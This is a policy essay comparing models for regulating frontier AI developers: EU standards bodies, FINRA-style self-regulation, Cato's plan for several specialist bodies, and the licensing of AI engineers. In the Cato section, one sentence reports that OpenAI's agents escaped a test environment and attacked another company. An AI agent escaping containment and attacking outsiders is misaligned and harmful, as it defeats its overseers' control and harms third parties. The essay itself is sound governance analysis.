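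One of the code's commitments still leaves much discretion. Developers must decide who is responsible for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks, and for checking that the whole system works. They must also give these people enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". An inspector can check whether a company has named someone, but would find it much harder to prove that its culture was unhealthy. Even the division of responsibilities needed explaining, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives developers a detailed checklist.

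### Influence without a verdict

A standards committee doesn't discipline anyone, so its members can't be too lenient with an accused colleague, as Tennessee's medical board was with Lapaglia. If companies have too much influence, it will show in what the standard requires. The standard might recommend a measure instead of requiring it, or require a company to follow a procedure instead of achieving a result.

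A standard on hiring software, for instance, could require companies to measure whether the software rejects more women than men and to record what they did about it, or it could set a maximum difference. Under the record-keeping requirement, software that unfairly rejected many women could pass if its maker kept good records. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards focused on process tend to make outcomes harder to enforce. A fixed limit has problems too, because a fair difference may depend on the job and on who applied, and a badly chosen limit would affect every company.

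A weak standard helps every company that follows it, whereas a lenient medical board decision returns one doctor to practice. In Britain an outside authority can appeal that decision, but a standard involves no individual verdict to appeal. The main safeguard is the Commission's review before publication. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object afterwards.

The Commission's review resembles the active supervision that the US Supreme Court required for North Carolina's dental board. Officials examine the substance of a standard, can reject it and do not compete in the market. They have used this power against ISO/IEC 42001. They also used it in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including passages that were too vague or too detailed. But rejecting a standard that is already late delays it further. The Commission could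 write its own "common specifications" instead, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to.

Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue that the Commission should do so for digital products that cause serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This makes most sense for questions on which engineers have no special authority, such as how much bias is acceptable. The Commission would still need engineers to turn its answer into a test.

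Changing who sits on the committee would probably matter less than changing who writes the drafts. An official on one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Giving civil society more seats would do little if its representatives had no time to draft. Giving the four recognised organisations votes might not change much either, since CEN has more than thirty national members. Paying independent experts to write full-time would address the shortage of drafters more directly. National bodies could also stop one company from speaking through several delegations.

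Disclosure would be easier to introduce. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for rules like those for its own expert groups, including publishing members' affiliations and making consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that those rules forbid conflicts of interest and would therefore exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason not to copy the ban, but consultants could name their clients and stay on the committee. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration in November, but encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more open.

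In November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum, another EU body, elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Forum only gives advice, so less depends on who chairs it. But JTC 21 could similarly give each editor who works for a company a co-editor from outside industry, who would see every change to the text before the national bodies voted on it.

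## Proposals for AI companies and engineers to regulate themselves

Companies help write Europe's AI standards but do not enforce them. Two American proposals would let practitioners both write and enforce the rules, as most licensing boards do. The first would create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The second would license individual AI engineers and have their peers discipline them.

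### How FINRA regulates brokers

The model for the first proposal is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. It is a private organisation, but firms must join it to trade securities for customers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts its membership at more than 3,000 firms and its budget, which comes from industry fees, at $1.3 billion. The SEC supervises FINRA, as it does the audit regulator.

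Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually pays less attention to the public's interests. Pellman worried similarly about public members of New York's medical board, though she thought the cause was their lunches with doctors rather than money.

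FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC can stop them. A major change goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.

FINRA's staff inspect firms, investigate suspected violations and bring charges. Many cases settle. The rest go to a hearing panel, which normally has one professional hearing officer and two people who work in the industry or have retired from it. Insiders therefore have a majority on the panel, but not on the board. The panel can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently.

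Several checks make it harder for a FINRA panel to be lenient with a colleague. FINRA publishes sanction guidelines, and its prosecutors can appeal to a committee, made up mostly of people from outside the industry, that can increase the sanction. A firm that loses there can appeal to the SEC, which can reduce the penalty but not raise it, and then to a federal court. If the SEC thinks FINRA was too lenient, it can bring its own case. Tennessee's medical board also has practitioner panels, but nobody outside the board can seek a harsher sanction.

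Some of FINRA's safeguards came out of scandals. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting many leading shares at odd eighths of a dollar. Quoting only in quarters kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. With a 25-cent gap, a customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid an extra $125. FINRA's predecessor had a duty to police the dealers, who were also its members. The SEC responded by requiring a more varied board, with seats for the public.

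### Thomas's plan for AI

Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants Congress to create a similar organisation for frontier developers and a new federal agency to supervise it. Companies above a certain size would have to join. He would measure size by factors such as computing power, revenue and research spending, so that the law covered leading developers but not small newcomers.

The organisation would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* describes the Forum's aims as supporting safety research, developing tests and sharing good practice. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it by April 2026. But the Forum can't make a company join, nor can it punish one for ignoring its advice.

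Under his plan, each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Company fees would pay for staff at market wages, and companies could lend their researchers to the committees that write audit rules. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties.

Suppose a new model scores above a set threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, it would have to fix the problem or withhold the model. A developer that released the model anyway could face a fine and suspension of the model. If the organisation did nothing, the agency could go to court itself, provided Congress gave it that power.

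Thomas argues that companies know things about their models that officials don't, and that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people with that knowledge. This is true, but a regulator can get expertise without giving companies votes. The American audit regulator pays its staff from a compulsory levy and gives accountants only two of its five board seats.

He also expects an industry body to update its rules much faster than Congress could. FINRA's procedure for minor changes supports this view, but industry involvement does not guarantee speed. The European committee on AI standards has plenty of industry experts and still missed its deadlines.

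Thomas's argument about competition is more distinctive. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in making promises alone while rivals raced ahead, and OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing. If all AI companies had to run the same tests, none would lose customers by being careful. Medical boards have no close equivalent to this problem. But a government agency could impose the same tests on everyone, so the argument supports compulsory rules more than it supports company seats on the board.

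### What companies and politicians have said

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States.

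Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his preferred regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration, because it would be a government agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release.

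The White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under this plan, a new regulator would report to the SEC and give industry a larger role in setting standards. The companies had commercial reasons to welcome the plan. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed another model at the government's request. Both companies considered these interventions excessive, and a regulator with settled rules would have been more predictable.

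The White House plan then stalled. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that officials told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body that would operate without government oversight, and they hoped to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce its standards. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list.

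| | FINRA | Thomas's plan | Hassabis's plan | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | Yes, above a certain size | Not at first | Membership rules undecided |
| Who sits on the board? | Public majority | One member per company, plus independent directors | Includes technical experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
| Who supervises it? | SEC | New federal agency | Federal government | Nobody in government |
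| What can it do to a company? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Fine it, suspend a model or bar the company | Eventually keep a model off the US market | Not announced |

The lack of supervision creates a legal problem as well as a political one. Thomas notes that federal law lets firms coordinate through FINRA without breaking antitrust law. The Standards Authority would have no such protection. Its founders could probably agree on a common safety test, but a rival could sue if they agreed to delay their models or shut out a company that refused to join. The founders might therefore avoid the strict measures that would make the body useful.

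Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it keeps the United States on a self-regulatory path. Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards an industry standard, but the commitment is a moral one, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation.

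Other groups, in a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. The signatories included Public Citizen, which also ranks the medical boards. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) says a self-regulatory organisation could do part of the work of regulating AI but never all of it.

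Congress has so far leaned towards government control, since all three main federal bills of late 2026 would put a regulator inside the Department of Commerce.

### Whether a dozen companies are easier to watch

Thomas accepts that companies might capture their own regulator, but says every design carries that risk, including the present one. Companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and he would rather they did it through a public process. His point about transparency is reasonable, but nothing in his plan would stop companies from lobbying privately as well, as professions with their own boards still do. The risk also varies between designs. Dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board, while no developer has a seat at the EU AI Office.

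He also argues that capture would be easier to spot in AI. FINRA has thousands of members, but an AI body might have a dozen, so the public and the agency could watch each one closely. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give this some support in *An FDA for AI?*, where they suggest that requiring government approval for new products may work best in industries with few firms, because the regulator can tell who is developing and testing what. They admit that nobody has proved this.

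Thomas's example of Bernie Madoff is less convincing. He says a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, but Madoff was a former chairman of Nasdaq, and the SEC failed to catch him because officials did not properly investigate several detailed warnings. That could happen just as easily with twelve companies. A frontier developer is also far harder to inspect than most brokers. For example, a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying a single question about its research.

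Thomas acknowledges that having few members also gives each one more power. To counter this, he proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. How well independent directors would work depends on how many there are, which he does not specify. If twelve companies each had a seat, they could outvote six independent directors two to one, and the board would need at least thirteen to match FINRA's rule that outsiders must have a majority.

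Funding would be concentrated too. Suppose the organisation spends $200 million a year and its largest member pays 30% of that. If membership were voluntary, that company could cut the budget by $60 million by leaving. Accountants used this kind of financial power against their old oversight board in 2000. Compulsory fees would remove the threat, as long as Congress or the agency set them and the companies could not vote to shrink the budget.

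The Council on Foreign Relations proposes a stricter division, in which AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but only money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining "safe." It compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits voluntary payments better than compulsory fees, because a bank could switch rating agencies.

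Compulsory fees would not change the fact that staff may later want jobs at the companies they oversee. An examiner who annoys one brokerage firm could still find work at thousands of others, but an AI tester who annoys three developers may have offended most of the employers in the field. Thomas also proposes that companies lend researchers to the committees that write audit rules, and those researchers would then return to companies bound by the rules they wrote.

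Rivalry might counteract some of this. A doctor in Memphis gains little when the board suspends one in Knoxville, but OpenAI could gain customers if the organisation suspended an Anthropic model. Rivals also know where to look for shortcuts. But each company would know that the same organisation would review its own models next year. The largest accounting firms also competed with one another, yet they never failed each other in a review.

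The companies may well be lenient with fellow members and strict with everyone else, as Tennessee's alarm contractors were. Thomas thinks incumbents would gain little from strict rules, because compliance would add little to the billions of dollars it already costs to build a frontier model. That argument holds for paperwork and testing, but not for a rule against publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. Such a rule would do OpenAI little harm but could ruin a company whose whole business is open models. Some people in the industry already fear that the Standards Authority will shut out open-source developers, according to 李. Hassabis's offer of board seats for these developers is therefore worth having, though they would need enough votes to affect decisions.

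### The constitutional limits on private regulators

The US Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which producers only proposed prices, and a government commission could approve or change them. Private bodies may therefore help regulate an industry if public officials keep the final authority.

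The Cato Institute argues that this condition undermines the case for a FINRA for AI. The more a private regulator can compel companies to do, the more government supervision it needs. That supervision brings approvals, appeals and delay, when speed was one of the main reasons for having a private regulator.

Securities regulation has moved toward closer government oversight of self-regulation for ninety years. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation fell short often enough that Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, including wider powers to review the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. The Cato Institute accepts that some of this added control was justified.

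In a recent case, the brokerage firm Alpine Securities sued after FINRA tried to expel it through a fast procedure. A federal appeals court ruled early in the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would in effect put the firm out of business. Opponents of the private authority that regulates American horse racing have raised similar objections.

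For AI, a months-long wait for a review would matter most in an emergency, such as a model helping people to attack hospitals. Medical boards can suspend a doctor immediately and hold the hearing afterwards, but they are state bodies. The simplest solution would be to give the supervising agency the power to issue emergency orders and let the private organisation request them.

The objection is weaker for updates to tests. FINRA can put minor changes into effect at once, and an AI organisation could do the same with a better cybersecurity test. But people would argue over which changes are minor. Lowering the score at which a model counts as dangerous might mean editing one number, yet it could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market.

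To review a rule properly, the supervising agency would also need people who understood frontier models. If it could hire them, there would be less need for a private regulator, but if it couldn't, it would tend to approve whatever the companies sent. That would fall short of the active supervision that the Supreme Court required for North Carolina's dental board. This doesn't make supervision unworkable, since checking a rule takes fewer people than writing one, but Congress would have to pay for a capable agency as well as a private organisation.

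#### Several small regulators instead of one

The Cato Institute proposes separate private bodies, each specialising in one kind of risk and answering to a federal agency that already deals with it. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, and a biological one to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the Department of Commerce's testing body, would decide which models the system covered and set minimum requirements for testing them.

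The private bodies would write standards, test models and carry out audits. Either a federal agency would impose any fines, suspensions and bans, or the private bodies would impose them subject to a prompt independent review before they took effect. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews and decide whether a company could release a model during an appeal. Separating the roles would also avoid a weakness of American licensing boards, whose members judge cases under rules they wrote.

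The plan is less persuasive on competition. The Cato Institute wants several bodies to compete within each field so that better testing methods emerge, but admits that companies might then look for the most lenient one. To prevent this, it proposes a common federal minimum standard and public comparisons of the evaluators' performance. Those comparisons would be hard to make for catastrophes that have never happened.

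Some risks also don't clearly belong to any one agency. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, the attack was a cybersecurity matter, but the underlying problem was that OpenAI had lost control of them. A cybersecurity body might study how the agents broke in and pay less attention to why they tried. Several bodies would also compete for the same few experts. The Council on Foreign Relations considers people who can test frontier models the scarcest resource in the field.

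### Licensing AI engineers

*Setting a Higher Bar* (Chinmayi Sharma, 2023) proposes regulating the people who build AI instead of the companies that employ them. Federal or state law would require AI engineers to hold a licence. A licensing body of AI engineers would set the qualifications, write compulsory codes of conduct and define what counts as building AI.

Discipline would work much as it does in medicine. If an engineer failed to check training data for privacy violations, a colleague or a member of the public could complain to a professional board. The board would investigate and could fine the engineer, put them on probation or, in serious cases, suspend or revoke their licence. People harmed by bad engineering could also sue for malpractice, and the court would judge the engineer by the profession's own standards.

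In her full article, Sharma uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show what licensing might prevent. Developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients and predict the spread of the disease, some within four weeks. Researchers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for real patients. Engineers who could lose their livelihoods over such mistakes would probably have taken more care.

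She also blames employers, who may order engineers to cut corners. A licensed engineer could refuse to skip a safety test by pointing to the code of conduct, and a company that overruled her would risk lawsuits. Engineers could also take their licences to a rival or start their own firms. Issuing licences to companies instead of engineers would strengthen the companies that already dominate the industry.

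Sharma regards government as vulnerable to capture and wants the profession to police itself instead. The record of medical boards is a serious problem for this argument because her system, like those in Tennessee and Georgia, puts practitioners in charge of the rules and relies on complaints to enforce them.

Complaints would be even scarcer in AI. Most complaints about doctors come from the public, because patients know when they have had an operation. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell who skipped a test or chose bad data. Colleagues would have to report one another, but hospitals, which also see mistakes from the inside, file few of the complaints about doctors. A board would need inspectors, or a duty to report with real penalties.

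It would also struggle to decide whom to blame. One surgeon usually performs an operation, but hundreds of people may work on a model, and an executive without a licence may decide to release it early. Sharma replies that executives depend on engineers to tell them what is feasible. That gives engineers some influence, but it would still be unfair to end a junior engineer's career over a deadline her employer set.

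Board members would have worked under such deadlines themselves. Loyd returned Lapaglia's licence partly because he saw himself in him, and an engineer might feel the same about a colleague who rushed a test. Sometimes that sympathy would be deserved. A panel with a lay majority and published guidance on sanctions could still consider pressure from an employer without treating it as an excuse for everything.

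Engineers might also use the licence to keep others out. Sharma wants the licensing body to define AI engineering so that it can update the definition as the technology changes. Tennessee's alarm board had similar freedom and used it to pursue a face-recognition start-up. Established engineers might decide that students, hobbyists or biologists who adapt a model for their own research need a licence too. Sharma recognises the danger of anticompetitive behaviour and recommends safeguards. An obvious safeguard would be to leave the definition to legislators, even if they updated it slowly.

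Finally, critics doubt that AI engineering has settled standards for a board to enforce, which is why the legal scholar Bryan Choi is sceptical of malpractice rules for AI engineers. Sharma answers that medicine also began with crude rules against the worst practices and refined them later. This answer seems right for basic errors like those in the COVID-19 tools, but it works less well for frontier models, whose developers disagree about how to test for dangerous behaviour. If a whole industry tests too little, an engineer who follows its custom could defend herself successfully in court.

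Licensing would give regulators a sanction they could use in practice, since they could suspend one engineer without shutting down a company that millions of people rely on. But a suspension would not take a dangerous model off the market, because the company could replace the engineer and keep selling the model.
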